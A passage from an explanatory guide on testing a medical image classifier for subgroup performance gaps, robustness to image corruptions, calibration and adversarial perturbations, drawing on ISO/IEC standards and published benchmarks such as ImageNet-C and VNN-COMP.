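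The simple formula is also unreliable for very small groups. If the model finds all ten cancers in a group, the formula gives a margin of zero. A better method, the Wilson interval, gives a range of 72% to 100%.

### Testing many groups at once

The *Gender Shades* results are a good reason to test intersecting groups, but each added group raises the chance of a false positive. If a team makes 20 independent comparisons at the usual 5% significance level and no real differences exist, it has a 64% chance (1 − 0.95²⁰) of finding at least one "significant" gap.

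The worst group will look worse than it is. Suppose developers test a cancer classifier on 20 groups with 40 cancers each, and its true sensitivity is 87% in every group. The lowest measured sensitivity would still be about 76% on average, by chance alone. Worst-group accuracy has the same problem when developers calculate it from many small groups.

TS 4213 lists two corrections for multiple comparisons. The Bonferroni correction divides the significance level by the number of comparisons, so 20 comparisons lower it from 5% to 0.25%. The other correction controls the false discovery rate, the expected share of false alarms among the gaps a team reports. It is less strict and suits a first search for gaps better.

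Strict corrections for multiple comparisons make it easier to miss real gaps. At the 0.25% level, the margin of error for a group with 40 cancers grows from 13 points to 21. A group with a measured sensitivity of 75% could then have a true sensitivity of almost 96%, so a statistician would have to report no significant difference from patients with lighter skin. A company could avoid finding significant gaps by testing many small groups and correcting heavily.

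A sensible compromise is to name a few groups in advance, collect enough cancer cases in each to test it properly, and treat results for all other groups as exploratory. If the classifier seems to do poorly on one of those other groups, developers can check it on new images, where they make only one comparison. They should also report the confidence interval for every group, since "no significant difference" can mean that there were too few patients to detect one.

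### Weak groups that nobody labelled

Some groups on which a model does poorly have no label of their own. The label "malignant" covers several cancers, including melanomas with little or no pigment, which don't look like the usual dark mole. If 40 of the 1,000 cancers in the test were of this kind and the model found half of them, they would make up 20 of its 130 misses, and a comparison by skin tone might not reveal this weakness.

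*Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (2019) reports performance differences of up to 20% on clinically important subsets. It describes three ways to look for such subsets. Experts can add finer labels to the test set, reviewers can look through the errors for patterns, or an algorithm can sort the images into groups.

Algorithms that look for such groups are called slice discovery tools. *HiBug2* (2025) explains that early tools use a network to turn each image into a list of numbers, so that similar pictures have similar numbers, and then cluster the misclassified images. A person or a captioning model then describes what the pictures in each cluster have in common. In newer tools, a multimodal model first tags every image with attributes, such as "hair" or "ruler", and the tool then searches for combinations of tags with high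 error rates.

Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023) tested whether the clusters lead people to the right conclusions in *Where Does My Model Underperform?*. They trained a network to recognise everyday objects, without planting any faults in it. Two tools, Domino and PlaneSpot, produced clusters of its failures, and a baseline picked misclassified pictures at random. Fifteen computer science students looked at 20 pictures from each cluster and wrote down where they thought the network did badly, such as "broccoli on pizza". The researchers gathered other pictures that matched each description and counted the description as correct if the network's accuracy was at least 20 points lower on them.

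| What the students saw | Correct descriptions |
|---|---|
| Clusters from Domino | 73% |
| Clusters from PlaneSpot | 49% |
| Random errors | 35% |

Only Domino was significantly better than random errors. The percentages cover the 136 of the 180 descriptions for which the researchers found enough matching pictures. The study was small and used ordinary photographs, so dermatologists looking at moles might do better or worse.

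Students' descriptions were no more likely to be correct when they fitted most of the pictures in a cluster. Descriptions that fitted at least 15 of the 20 pictures were correct 60% of the time, compared with 61% for all the descriptions from the two tools. Three students saw each cluster, and all three agreed on only a quarter of the clusters.

Johnson and colleagues think the cause is that the tools look for errors. Suppose 200 of the cancers in the lesion test have a ruler in the picture and the model misses 26 of them, which is 13%, the same as its overall miss rate. A tool that groups similar failures might show a reviewer 20 pictures with rulers, including 16 missed cancers. The reviewer would naturally blame the rulers without seeing the other 180 pictures, which bring the miss rate back down to 13%. The remedy is to find every picture that fits the description and measure performance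 on all of them. *What Is Wrong with My Model?* (2024) presents a tool for doing this and treats slice discovery as a source of hypotheses.

Tools that find weak groups are hard to test because nobody has a full list of a real model's weaknesses. *Domino* (2022) proposes counting how often a tool recovers weak groups that the testers already know about. *GH-ESD* (2025) criticizes existing benchmarks for relying mainly on artificial correlations, such as birds pasted onto the wrong background, and introduces a benchmark that experts annotated from real failures. This benchmark covers models that locate or outline objects, so it does not directly show how well the tools work on classifiers.

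*CB-SLICE* (2026) reports that its clusters mostly contain pictures from a single known failure group. It argues that this purity is a better measure than how much of the group a cluster captures, because small, pure clusters are easier to act on. But a pure cluster can be an unrepresentative part of a larger group, so a high purity score does not rule out the ruler mistake.

Results on medical images are encouraging but mixed. *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* (2026) tested group-discovery tools on a model that detects enlarged hearts in chest X-rays, comparing the discovered groups with those in patients' records. It found that the tools can systematically expose performance gaps in both real data and synthetic tests, and that the discovered groups can help reduce bias. *Beyond Metadata* (2026) cautions that such groups may mean little to a doctor.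 To act on a performance gap, a clinic needs a description such as "misses cancers under the nails", not just a cluster number.

*Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) identifies a blind spot in methods that cluster a model's internal features. Training encourages a network to discard details that don't help diagnosis, such as small differences in how a machine took the picture. Those details can still cause errors, but if the features no longer contain them, clustering cannot find the affected images. A team that suspects a camera problem should therefore run a discovery tool and also measure image properties, such as sharpness and noise, directly.

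### What the biometrics standard adds

Face recognition already has an International Standard for measuring gaps between groups. ISO/IEC 19795-10, *Quantifying biometric system performance variation across demographic groups* (2024), also covers systems that recognise people by fingerprints or other characteristics. These systems compare two samples and decide whether they come from the same person. They can make a false match, which accepts two different people as one, or a false non-match, which fails to recognise the same person.

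Comparing two faces differs statistically from classifying one image. A hundred people with one photograph each provide 4,950 pairs of different people, so false match rates can rest on far more comparisons than people, but those comparisons aren't independent. The testers also set the base rate by choosing how many matching pairs to include, whereas the share of malignant lesions depends on the patients. The standard excludes software that estimates gender, age or emotion, so it would not have covered the products in *Gender Shades*.

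Several of its methods would still work for classifiers, such as expressing gaps both as differences and as ratios. The lesion model misses 10% of cancers on lighter skin and 25% on darker skin, a difference of 15 points and a ratio of 2.5. A model that missed 1% and 2.5% would have the same ratio but a difference of only 1.5 points, so neither figure is enough on its own.

For more than two groups, one of the standard's measures divides the highest error rate by the geometric mean of all the groups' rates. With miss rates of 10%, 15% and 25%, the result is 1.6. The measure is undefined if any group has no errors, because the geometric mean is then zero. *Demographic Fairness in Multimodal LLMs* (2026), which tests how well chatbot-style models match faces, describes several competing formulas for combining gaps between groups into one score, and notes that the standard prescribes none of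 them.

The standard is stricter than many developers would be about how testers determine people's groups. Testers should record each person's group when they take the pictures, rather than infer it from them. A distorting lens, for example, could affect both the guess about someone's group and the match, and create a false link between them. If the makers of the lesion classifier have only old photographs, they would have to consider and document that risk.

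Like the standards for classifiers, ISO/IEC 19795-10 does not set an acceptable performance gap between groups, though it invites regulators and buyers to specify one. ISO/IEC began revising it in January 2025, three months after publishing it.

Its most useful requirement is a written test plan. Before the test, the tester must state which groups to compare, what size of gap matters, how many people the test needs, and what risks of a false alarm and of missing a real gap are acceptable. If the lesion makers had done this for their 5-point limit, they would have found their test too small. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference between 90% and 85% sensitivity, they would need about 680 cancers in each group, but they have 200 on darker skin.

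## Measure performance under changed conditions

All the lesion classifier's results so far come from one set of photographs. A clinic will also take some that are blurred, dim or badly framed, and it may replace its camera. CEN-CENELEC's draft standard on computer vision, prEN 18281, cautions that accuracy metrics measure performance at one point in time and do not, on their own, guarantee that performance will stay stable. For robustness, the draft still refers readers to Part 2 of prEN 18229, which DIN now lists as Part 5. The ISO/IEC 24029 series contains the detailed methods.

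### Measurement, trial and proof

TR 24029-1, ISO/IEC's 2021 overview, groups methods of assessing robustness into statistical, empirical and formal. Statistical methods measure performance on chosen data, then again after conditions change. Empirical methods rely on experiment, observation and expert judgement, such as having nurses try the classifier in a clinic for a month. These methods can reveal problems that nobody thought to measure, but another team may not get the same result. Formal methods prove mathematically that a property holds for every input in a defined region, for example that changing a given photograph's brightness by up to 5% never alters the output.

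The overview also sets out a workflow: state the robustness goals, plan the tests, run them, analyse and interpret the results, and decide whether the system has met the goals. If it has not, the team returns to an earlier step and may add goals or "modify or add metrics". Such changes are reasonable when a test turns out to measure the wrong thing, but a team could also keep changing the metric until the model passes. A buyer should therefore ask to see the first plan as well as the final one.

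CEN adopted the overview as a European technical report in December 2023. In late 2025, *Lost in Vagueness* described it as the only international standard on robustness that the EU had adopted. It contains no requirements because it is a technical report. The requirements are in the draft of Part 3 (24029-3), which covers statistical methods. ISO/IEC closed the enquiry vote on that draft on 28 April 2026.

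### Performance drops and pass-or-fail tests

The ISO/IEC draft requires testers to first document whether they are assessing in-domain robustness (blur from the clinic's own camera) or out-of-distribution robustness (pictures from patients' phones). Where the method needs it, they also specify how the system should respond. Stability means that the output does not change under a given perturbation. A mole has no right way up, so rotating the photograph should not affect the answer. Sensitivity, in the draft's sense, means that the output or the model's confidence may change within a limit. Slightly dimmer light might lower a lesion's score from 0.62 to 0.58, but should not lower it to 0.31.

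The simplest assessment is the performance drop:

drop = performance in normal conditions − performance in changed conditions

The system counts as robust if the drop in performance is below a limit set beforehand. ISO/IEC considers this approach especially useful for out-of-distribution robustness. For in-domain robustness, it suggests running many small pass-or-fail tests and comparing the share that fail with a limit.

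Suppose the makers blur the 200 pictures of cancers on darker skin and run the model on both versions:

| | Found when blurred | Missed when blurred |
|---|---|---|
| Found when sharp | 116 | 34 |
| Missed when sharp | 4 | 46 |

The model found 150 cancers in the sharp pictures and 120 in the blurred ones, a drop of 15 percentage points. Its answer changed for 38 of the 200 pictures, so it failed 19% of the stability tests. The 46 cancers it missed both times count as passes because its answer stayed the same, so a model that labelled every lesion benign would pass every test. But stability tests need no diagnoses, so a clinic could run them on yesterday's photographs before any biopsy results arrived.

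### Choosing the test images

The draft distinguishes three types of dataset for robustness tests:

| Dataset | What it contains | Lesion example |
|---|---|---|
| Common dataset | Ordinary images, which software then alters | Clinic photographs with added blur |
| Instance-level contrastive data | Pairs that differ only in the tested condition | The same mole photographed with and without flash |
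| Set-level contrastive data | Two separate sets, one normal and one abnormal | Photographs from the clinic's old camera and from its new one |

Comparing each sharp picture with its own blurred copy gives a more precise result. In the blur test, the 15-point drop has a margin of error of just under 6 points. With 200 sharp pictures and 200 blurred pictures of different patients, the margin would be about 9 points. The draft compares the measured drop with the limit without requiring an allowance for chance, although the 2021 overview recommends a suitable statistical test.

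Separate sets can also combine the effects of two changes. If the old camera's photographs came from a clinic where a fifth of the cancers were on darker skin, and the new camera's from one where half were, overall sensitivity would be 4.5 points lower on the new camera's set even if the cameras were identical. The draft requires the *main* difference between the sets to be the tested condition, but it permits different sources and sizes. Developers should therefore compare the cameras within each skin-tone group.

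Testers must examine each perturbation separately where possible, and then meaningful combinations. Eight perturbations form 28 pairs, so testers will need to choose among them, perhaps starting with blur and dim light because the slow shutter speeds used in dim rooms cause blur. ISO/IEC also recommends retesting when developers move a model to different hardware. Developers often fit a model on a handheld device by storing its weights with fewer digits, which can change how it classifies the same photographs.

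### ImageNet-C, the usual model for a corruption test

Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, turned a loose idea of "poor image quality" into a repeatable test. They took the ImageNet validation pictures and applied 15 corruptions, which fall under noise, blur, weather and digital damage. Each has five levels of severity, making 75 altered versions in all. Some corruptions are harder than others, so they divided each network's errors by those of AlexNet, an early network from 2012. For corruption *c*, with *E* the error rate at severity *s*:

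corruption error(*c*) = sum of *E*(*s*, *c*) over five severities / the same sum for AlexNet

Averaging over the 15 corruptions gives the mean corruption error:

| Network | Error on clean images | Clean error as a share of AlexNet's | Mean corruption error |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 43.5% | 100% | 100% |
| ResNet-18 | 30.2% | 69% | 84.7% |
| VGG-19 | 27.6% | 63% | 88.9% |
| ResNet-50 | 23.9% | 55% | 76.7% |

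ResNet-50 made 45% fewer errors than AlexNet on clean pictures but only about 23% fewer on corrupted ones. To separate robustness from general accuracy, Hendrycks and Dietterich subtracted each network's clean error before dividing:

relative corruption error(*c*) = sum of [*E*(*s*, *c*) − clean error] / the same sum for AlexNet

Suppose a corruption raised AlexNet's average error to 80% and ResNet-50's to 61%. ResNet-50's corruption error would be 76%, a clear improvement, but its relative corruption error would be 102% because it lost slightly more accuracy than AlexNet did. On the real data, robustness appeared to decline from AlexNet to ResNet by the relative measure.

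The average combines very different results. ResNet-50's corruption error was 57% for changes in brightness and 89% for frosted-glass blur. A company could therefore improve its classifier's average a lot by doing well on corruptions that its users rarely encounter.

Hendrycks and Dietterich advised against training networks on the test corruptions, since earlier work had found that training on one kind of blur did not generalize to others. They also built a companion test, ImageNet-P, from sequences of more than 30 frames in which a picture changes very slightly, for instance by shifting one pixel at a time. It measures how often the predicted category changes, so it is a stability test in the draft's sense.

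The developers of the lesion model could use this design but choose their own image corruptions, since snow and frost are irrelevant to a clinic. They might test poor focus, hand movement, glare and file compression, use real clinic photographs to set five severity levels for each, and replace AlexNet with the previous version of their model as the baseline.

### When the average passes and a group fails

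In the acceptance criteria, the makers allowed sensitivity to fall by at most 7 points under the agreed blur. These are the results:

| | Cancers found, sharp | Cancers found, blurred | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lighter skin | 720 of 800 (90%) | 688 of 800 (86%) | 4 points |
| Darker skin | 150 of 200 (75%) | 120 of 200 (60%) | 15 points |
| Everyone | 870 of 1,000 (87%) | 808 of 1,000 (80.8%) | 6.2 points |

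The classifier passes even though blur has widened the gap in sensitivity between the groups from 15 to 26 percentage points, and the model now misses two in five cancers on darker skin.

If *d* is again the share of cancers that occur on darker skin, the blur lowers overall sensitivity by 4 + 11*d* points. This fall stays within the limit only if *d* is below about 27%. At the clinic where half the cancers are on darker skin, sensitivity falls by 9.5 points, from 82.5% to 73%, so the model fails.

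A bias test on sharp pictures would have missed this extra loss, and so would a robustness test on all groups combined. TS 12791, the ISO/IEC specification on unwanted bias, requires organisations to test extreme data inputs for each at-risk group, to find variations in robustness that could result in unwanted bias. The 24029-3 draft requires testers to evaluate robustness in each part of the domain against that part's threshold, but it lets them decide whether to divide the domain by group, and they must justify any division they make. A company that follows only the robustness draft could therefore report only the 6.2-point fall.

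TS 12791 defines extreme data as outliers in the real-world distribution, so what counts as extreme depends on whose images that distribution includes. The makers chose a level of blur that one clinic photograph in twenty exceeds. In their training data, 8% of the darker-skin images had too much blur or glare to use, compared with 2% of the lighter-skin images. If clinics have the same pattern, blur that is extreme for patients overall could be fairly ordinary for patients with darker skin. Testing several levels of blur in each group would show where performance starts to fall.

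Testing two groups under eight perturbations at three levels gives 48 results, and splitting the groups further by age or sex leaves few cancers for each result. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) shows the risk of tuning a model on very small groups. In all but one of its datasets, the smallest groups had two validation images each. Validation scores considerably overestimated performance on the test data and sometimes led to the wrong settings, because a model can classify two images correctly by luck. Blurring the same two images in five ways would not help much, because it adds no patients.

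A limit on the drop in accuracy can also favour the worse model. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) compares a model whose accuracy falls from 80% to 75% with one whose accuracy falls from 90% to 76%. It calls the first more robust, and only the first would pass a 7-point limit, although the second is more accurate in both conditions. The makers of the lesion classifier can avoid this by also applying their 80% minimum for each group to the blurred pictures. The classifier would then pass for lighter skin, at 86%, but fail for darker skin, at 60%.

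### Estimating rare failures

Some failures are too rare to appear in an ordinary test. If a model passes *n* independent tests without failing, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, at 95% confidence. To support a claim of fewer than one failure in 100,000, a company would need about 300,000 tests without a failure.

The ISO/IEC draft describes ways to estimate such probabilities with less testing. One is multi-level splitting, which breaks a rare event into a series of more common ones. Suppose the makers want to know how often random sensor noise would change the label of a correctly flagged cancer to "benign". They make 1,000 noisy copies of the photograph and keep the 100 with the lowest malignancy scores. They then generate new noise patterns close to those 100, keep the lowest tenth again, and repeat. If the fifth round is the first in which the copies they keep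 score below the decision threshold, the estimated probability is 0.1⁵, or one in 100,000.

The draft requires the estimate to stay below a critical probability set in advance. According to the draft, these methods can find counterexamples but, unlike formal proof, cannot guarantee that none exist. The estimate also applies only to one photograph and the type of noise the tester assumed, and real sensor faults may look quite different.

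### Whether artificial damage predicts real change

Adding blur with software is much easier than photographing thousands of new patients, so it matters whether a model that performs well on artificially corrupted images also performs well on images from new places and cameras.

Taori and colleagues tested 204 ImageNet models in 213 conditions, some with artificially altered images and others with new, unaltered ones. Because accurate models tend to do better in every condition, they calculated each model's effective robustness, which is its accuracy under the changed conditions minus the accuracy expected from its score on ordinary images.

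Effective robustness to corruptions had a correlation of only 0.24 with effective robustness on the re-collected pictures, so one accounts for about 6% of the variation in the other. A few individual corruptions, including brightness and one kind of blur, were better predictors than the average of all corruptions, but models trained with them did not gain much on new pictures. Training on larger and more varied collections was the only approach that helped across several natural changes, though not every model trained on more data improved. In the best case on the re-collected pictures, it reduced an expected drop of 8.6 points to 7.5.

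A medical study is more favourable to artificial tests. *Benchmarking the Robustness of Deep Neural Networks to Common Corruptions* (2022) designed corruptions specifically for microscope slides and compared networks' errors on them with their errors on a separate test set:

| Dataset | Correlation of test error with error on clean validation images | Correlation of test error with error on corrupted images |
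|---|---|---|
| Patchcamelyon | 0.37 | 0.51 |
| LocalTCT | −0.02 | 0.45 |

On LocalTCT, clean validation images were useless for choosing a network, and corrupted ones helped somewhat. The slide study used raw error rates, while Taori and colleagues removed the effect of general accuracy, so the two studies do not flatly contradict each other. The corruptions also imitated faults that occur in pathology laboratories, which supports designing tests around the intended domain. However, a correlation of about 0.5 is too weak for corrupted images to replace images from a new hospital.

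Developers might hope to skip the new images altogether and predict accuracy from the original test. For many kinds of photograph this works surprisingly well. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, trained more than 3,000 models and plotted their accuracy on familiar data against their accuracy on new data. They stretched both scales so that a gain near 100% counted for more than the same gain near 50%. R² is the share of the variation in new accuracy that a straight line explains:

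| Change | R² |
|---|---|
| Re-collected ImageNet pictures | 0.996 |
| Satellite images from later years, scored on the worst region | 0.98 |
| Wildlife cameras in new places, pre-trained models | 0.88 |
| Wildlife cameras in new places, models trained from scratch | 0.54 |
| Random noise added to small photographs | 0.44 |
| Tissue slides from a new hospital | No clear line |

The straight lines also have a possible explanation. In a simplified mathematical model, Miller and colleagues let a change shrink the distance between two categories by a factor α and widen the spread within each by a factor γ. They proved that, for simple linear classifiers,

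Φ⁻¹(new accuracy) ≈ (α / γ) × Φ⁻¹(old accuracy)

where Φ⁻¹ converts a percentage into a number of standard deviations. If α is 0.7 and γ is 1, a model with 95% accuracy falls to about 87.5%, and one with 90% falls to about 81.5%. The result assumes that the change has nothing to do with what a particular model learned. It can break down if the change spreads the data out more in some directions than in others, as ordinary random noise does. When the researchers shaped the noise to match the natural variation in the photographs, R² rose from 0.44 to 0.93.

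The most important exception for the lesion classifier is the tissue slides, which hospitals stained and scanned differently. Models with 95% accuracy at the hospitals that supplied their training data ranged from about 50%, no better than guessing, to 95% at a new hospital. Averaging ten training runs did not remove these differences. Heavily altering the training images reduced them, but pre-training on ImageNet did not make accuracy at the new hospital easier to predict. A company that tested only at its original hospitals could not have identified the models that would fail elsewhere.

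### When the model has seen the damage before

Corruption tests were meant to show how well a network handled corruptions absent from its training data. In *LAION-C*, Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) argue that ImageNet-C no longer does this for models trained on huge collections from the web. They searched LAION, one of those collections, and easily found pictures with similar blur, noise, weather and compression. Recent models also score so highly on ImageNet-C that it barely separates them.

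Li and colleagues' replacement uses six deliberately strange distortions, such as rebuilding a picture as a mosaic of other pictures or covering it with geometric shapes. They applied each distortion at five intensities to 273 images in each of 16 broad categories, making more than 130,000 test images. They tested 58 vision models on the full set, and GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro on a sample. Most models did far worse than on ImageNet-C and differed more from one another. Nineteen people also classified distorted pictures in a darkened laboratory after seeing each for 2.5 seconds. The best models matched or beat the best people, whereas in earlier results people had been more robust. Much stronger multimodal models have since replaced GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro.

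If a lesion classifier handles blurred images of moles well because it trained on thousands of them, the clinic benefits, and patients are no worse off than if the classifier had handled blur equally well without that training. Prior exposure becomes a problem when a company uses a good ImageNet-C score as evidence that its model will handle changes nobody has listed. *LAION-C* is better suited to that claim, but its distortions are so artificial that a good score would not show that a model can handle a new clinic's lighting.

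### Confidence is a poor sign of robustness

Among its other measures, the ISO/IEC draft includes entropy, a measure of how uncertain a model's output is. For a model that gives a lesion a probability *p* of being malignant,

entropy = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂ (1 − *p*)

A probability of 0.5 has an entropy of 1, and one of 0.99 has an entropy of about 0.08. The draft treats lower entropy across all predictions as a sign of greater robustness.

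Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) give a strong reason to doubt this in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*. They trained networks to recognise handwritten digits and then showed them pictures of letters, so every possible answer was wrong. The networks still gave confident, low-entropy answers with most of the methods tested. Under the draft's measure, a network that confidently labels a letter as a seven would count as more robust than one that is unsure.

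Ovadia and colleagues also applied 80 distortions to everyday photographs. As the distortions grew stronger, accuracy fell and confidence became a worse guide to whether an answer was right. Temperature scaling, a common way of adjusting confidence to match accuracy, worked well on ordinary test pictures but much less well on heavily distorted ones. Averaging the predictions of several separately trained networks worked better on the distorted pictures, and five networks gave most of the benefit. These networks are old and small by current standards, but the flaw in the measure does not depend on their age.

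Developers can also lower entropy without improving anything. If they triple the log-odds of every output, a probability of 0.7 becomes 0.93 and its entropy falls from 0.88 to 0.38. With a decision threshold of 0.5, every lesion gets the same answer as before.

The draft seems inconsistent here, because elsewhere it accepts that a system can be robust by recognising an unusual input and handing it to a person. A classifier that becomes less confident on unusual pictures makes that easier. A better test compares confidence with accuracy in each condition. Expected calibration error, which CEN-CENELEC includes in prEN 18281, sorts predictions into bands of similar confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy across the bands. If the lesion model is 95% confident about a set of blurred pictures but right about only 80% of them, that band has a gap of 15 points. As with sensitivity,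 the makers should calculate this error separately for each group.

### What cross-validation can show

In cross-validation, developers divide their data into, say, five parts called folds. They train a network on four, test it on the fifth, and repeat until they have tested on every fold. The ISO/IEC draft suggests that similar scores across the folds indicate a robust model that generalises well, but it calls the method "only a rough estimation".

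Similar scores indicate much less if all the folds share one source. When developers divide pictures from a single hospital at random, every fold has the same cameras, practices and patients. The pneumonia networks that recognised hospitals would have scored consistently in every fold, because the shortcut was in all of them. The scores do show how much the result depends on which of the hospital's pictures the developers happened to train on.

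Differences in scores between folds are also ambiguous. If each fold contained 40 cancers on darker skin, the measured sensitivity of a network with a true sensitivity of 75% would typically vary by about 7 points between folds by chance. Each fold also tests a newly trained network, so the results measure the training method more than the particular model a clinic will use.

Developers with data from five hospitals can make cross-validation more informative by putting each hospital in its own fold, so that the network is always tested on a hospital it was not trained on. A large drop in performance at one hospital is then a real warning. Good results at all five are still evidence from only five hospitals, which may all use the same make of camera.

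Collecting correct diagnoses at each new clinic takes time, so researchers have built methods that estimate accuracy from a model's outputs on unlabelled images. *ODP-Bench* (2025) compared many of these methods and found that they failed when groups in the data had a strong but misleading link to the categories, as when most cancers on darker skin come from one camera. They ranked results reasonably well on groups without such a link, which the benchmark formed from the categories of a dataset of pictures in several styles. Average rank correlations there were between 0.64 and 0.79. A clinic usually cannot tell in advance whether its data has a misleading link, and the methods fail when it does, which is also when an unnoticed shortcut is most likely to harm a group of patients.

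## Test against worst-case changes to the image

An adversarial example is an image that someone has altered slightly to make a classifier get it wrong. The change is often too small for people to see. Blur, dim light and new cameras also cause errors, but by accident. ISO's draft 24029-3 counts resistance to adversarial examples as part of in-domain robustness.

A perturbation budget limits how much the attacker may change. The most common budget, written ε, caps the change to each red, green and blue value separately. These values run from 0 to 255, so a budget of 8/255 lets every value change by up to 8. Another common budget caps the total change, calculated as the square root of the sum of the squared changes. A model's robust accuracy is the share of images it classifies correctly whatever the attacker does within the budget.

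Testers cannot try every possible change to an image. A 32 × 32 pixel RGB image has 3,072 values, and changing each by at most 2 levels up or down gives 5³⁰⁷² possible images, a number with more than 2,000 digits. Testers therefore either search for a change that causes an error or try to prove that none exists.

### Searching for an error

Projected gradient descent (PGD) is a standard search method. Training changes a network's weights to lower the loss, whereas PGD leaves the weights alone and changes the image to raise it:

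1. Start at a random point within the budget, or at the original image.
2. Calculate the gradient, which gives the effect on the loss of a tiny change to each pixel value.
3. Move every value by a small fixed step in the direction that raises the loss.
4. If a value has left the budget or the range from 0 to 255, move it back to the nearest allowed value. (This is the projection.)
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4, then start again from other random points.

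Take a toy classifier that sees only two pixel values, *a* and *b*, and calls a lesion malignant if the score 2*a* − *b* − 0.5 is above zero. At *a* = 0.6 and *b* = 0.4 the score is 0.3. With a budget of 0.12 and steps of 0.05, PGD starting from the original point lowers the score to zero in two steps, which is enough to hide the cancer, and takes it below zero in the third:

| | *a* | *b* | Score |
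|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| Step 1 | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.15 |
| Step 2 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.00 |
| Step 3, before projection | 0.45 | 0.55 | −0.15 |
| Step 3, after projection | 0.48 | 0.52 | −0.06 |

The fast gradient sign method takes one step as large as the budget allows. That would be enough here, because the score changes at a constant rate. In a real network the best direction changes along the way, so a single step can miss errors that PGD finds.

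PGD can miss errors too. An attack that misses errors overestimates robust accuracy, and no attack can underestimate it. Suppose the developers try to defend the toy classifier by rounding *a* and *b* to one decimal place. Tiny changes no longer affect the score, so the gradient is zero and PGD has no direction to follow. But with a budget of 0.16, an attacker could still choose *a* = 0.44 and *b* = 0.56, which round to 0.4 and 0.6 and give a score of −0.3.

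Shah, Visavadiya and Padala (2026) recount in *GF-Score* that researchers showed in 2018 that many published defences obscured the network's gradients without making it robust. This finding led to AutoAttack, a set of complementary attacks that testers run together, and to RobustBench, a public leaderboard that ranks models by their accuracy under AutoAttack.

*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes a yearly contest for programs that try to prove or disprove the robustness of networks. One set of 60 problems included errors that its designers had hidden from methods such as PGD. The best program found 45 of them, but a simple entry that searched with PGD found none, so a developer who ran only PGD on these networks would have had no warning. Ordinary networks, which are not built to defeat PGD, probably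 hide far fewer errors.

The 24029-3 draft does little to rule out weak tests. It describes adversarial robustness as the misclassification rate at a fixed maximum perturbation. It lists the fast gradient sign method and PGD among the methods a tester can use, but doesn't set a minimum number of steps or restarts. By comparison, the images in one set of contest problems were screened with 100 steps of PGD from each of 1,000 starting points. A buyer should ask for the attack's settings as well as its result.

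### Proving that no error exists

Part 2 of the series, ISO/IEC's *Methodology for the use of formal methods* (2023), covers mathematical proof. It describes three steps: write the system as a mathematical model, state the requirement mathematically, and apply a method that returns a proof, a counterexample or an inconclusive result.

The toy classifier is simple enough to do this by hand. The model is the score 2*a* − *b* − 0.5. The requirement is that the score stays above zero when *a* and *b* each move by up to *e* from 0.6 and 0.4. Lowering *a* by *e* reduces the score by 2*e*, and raising *b* by *e* reduces it by another *e*. No other allowed change does more damage, so

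lowest score = 0.3 − 3*e*

This is above zero whenever *e* is less than 0.1, which proves that no attack within such a budget can change the classification. With a budget of 0.12, the point that PGD found changes the classification.

The standard requires the same elements. A stability criterion "shall" define the range of inputs, the range of outputs and the property the developer expects to hold. The question can be closed ("is the label stable for *e* = 0.05?") or open ("what is the largest stable range?"), and the toy proof answers both. Developers comparing two networks must apply the criterion to the same task, inputs and objective. Otherwise a company could prove its own model stable over a smaller range than a competitor's and present the two results as equal.

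Most of these proofs are local, meaning they cover changes to one image. ISO/IEC gives the example of proving that a photograph of a car keeps its label when rotated by up to 5 degrees, and warns that the guarantee does not extend to other photographs. Similarly, proving that the lesion classifier is stable on 700 of the test images does not guarantee that it will be stable on the next patient's image. A global proof would cover every possible input, but someone would first have to define mathematically which arrays of pixels are pictures of moles.

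### How bounds pass through a network

A real network has many layers, so the proof has to track the range of possible values from each layer to the next. The simplest method calculates a lower and upper limit for each unit's value. These limits always include every value the unit can take, but the range between them is often much too wide.

Let *a* lie between 0.5 and 0.7 and *b* between 0.3 and 0.5. Suppose that one unit calculates *a* + *b*, another calculates *a* − *b*, and the output is the difference between them:

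| | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| *a* + *b* | 0.8 | 1.2 |
| *a* − *b* | 0.0 | 0.4 |
| Output, from the two ranges above | 0.4 | 1.2 |
| Output, true range | 0.6 | 1.0 |

The output equals 2*b* because the two *a*s cancel. The simple method misses this cancellation because it combines the lowest *a* + *b* with the highest *a* − *b*, which would need *a* to be 0.5 and 0.7 at once. If the requirement were an output above 0.5, the network would meet it but the method could not prove it. Such errors accumulate over many layers until the calculated range is too wide to be useful.

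Better programs keep track of how each unit depends on the original pixels, which solves this example exactly. They can still be inexact for the most common type of unit, the ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. If a unit's input could be anywhere from −1 to 1, the graph of its output is a bent line, and the straight lines the program uses to enclose it also enclose values the unit can't produce. The program can remove this error by splitting the problem into negative and positive cases and proving each separately. But 30 such units can require up to 2³⁰, or about a billion, cases. Branch-and-bound methods choose which units to split first and drop each case once they have proved it.

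The best programs at the 2026 contest combined these two ideas and ran on graphics processors. The table gives the most successful program's results on some of the image problems:

| Problems | Number | Proved stable | Error found | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small photographs, 100 categories | 200 | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| Small photographs, 200 categories | 200 | 139 | 38 | 23 |
| Networks trained to be provable | 60 | 27 | 11 | 22 |
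| Traffic signs, networks with mostly two-valued weights | 45 | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| ImageNet photographs, 138 million weights | 18 | 18 | 0 | 0 |

The designers of the first three sets deliberately included hard problems, so these success rates don't represent typical images. The perfect score on ImageNet photographs is less impressive because some of those problems let only a single pixel change. On the traffic signs, the best program found 36 errors, the second-best 22 and the third-best only one, so a tester who relies on one tool could miss many errors.

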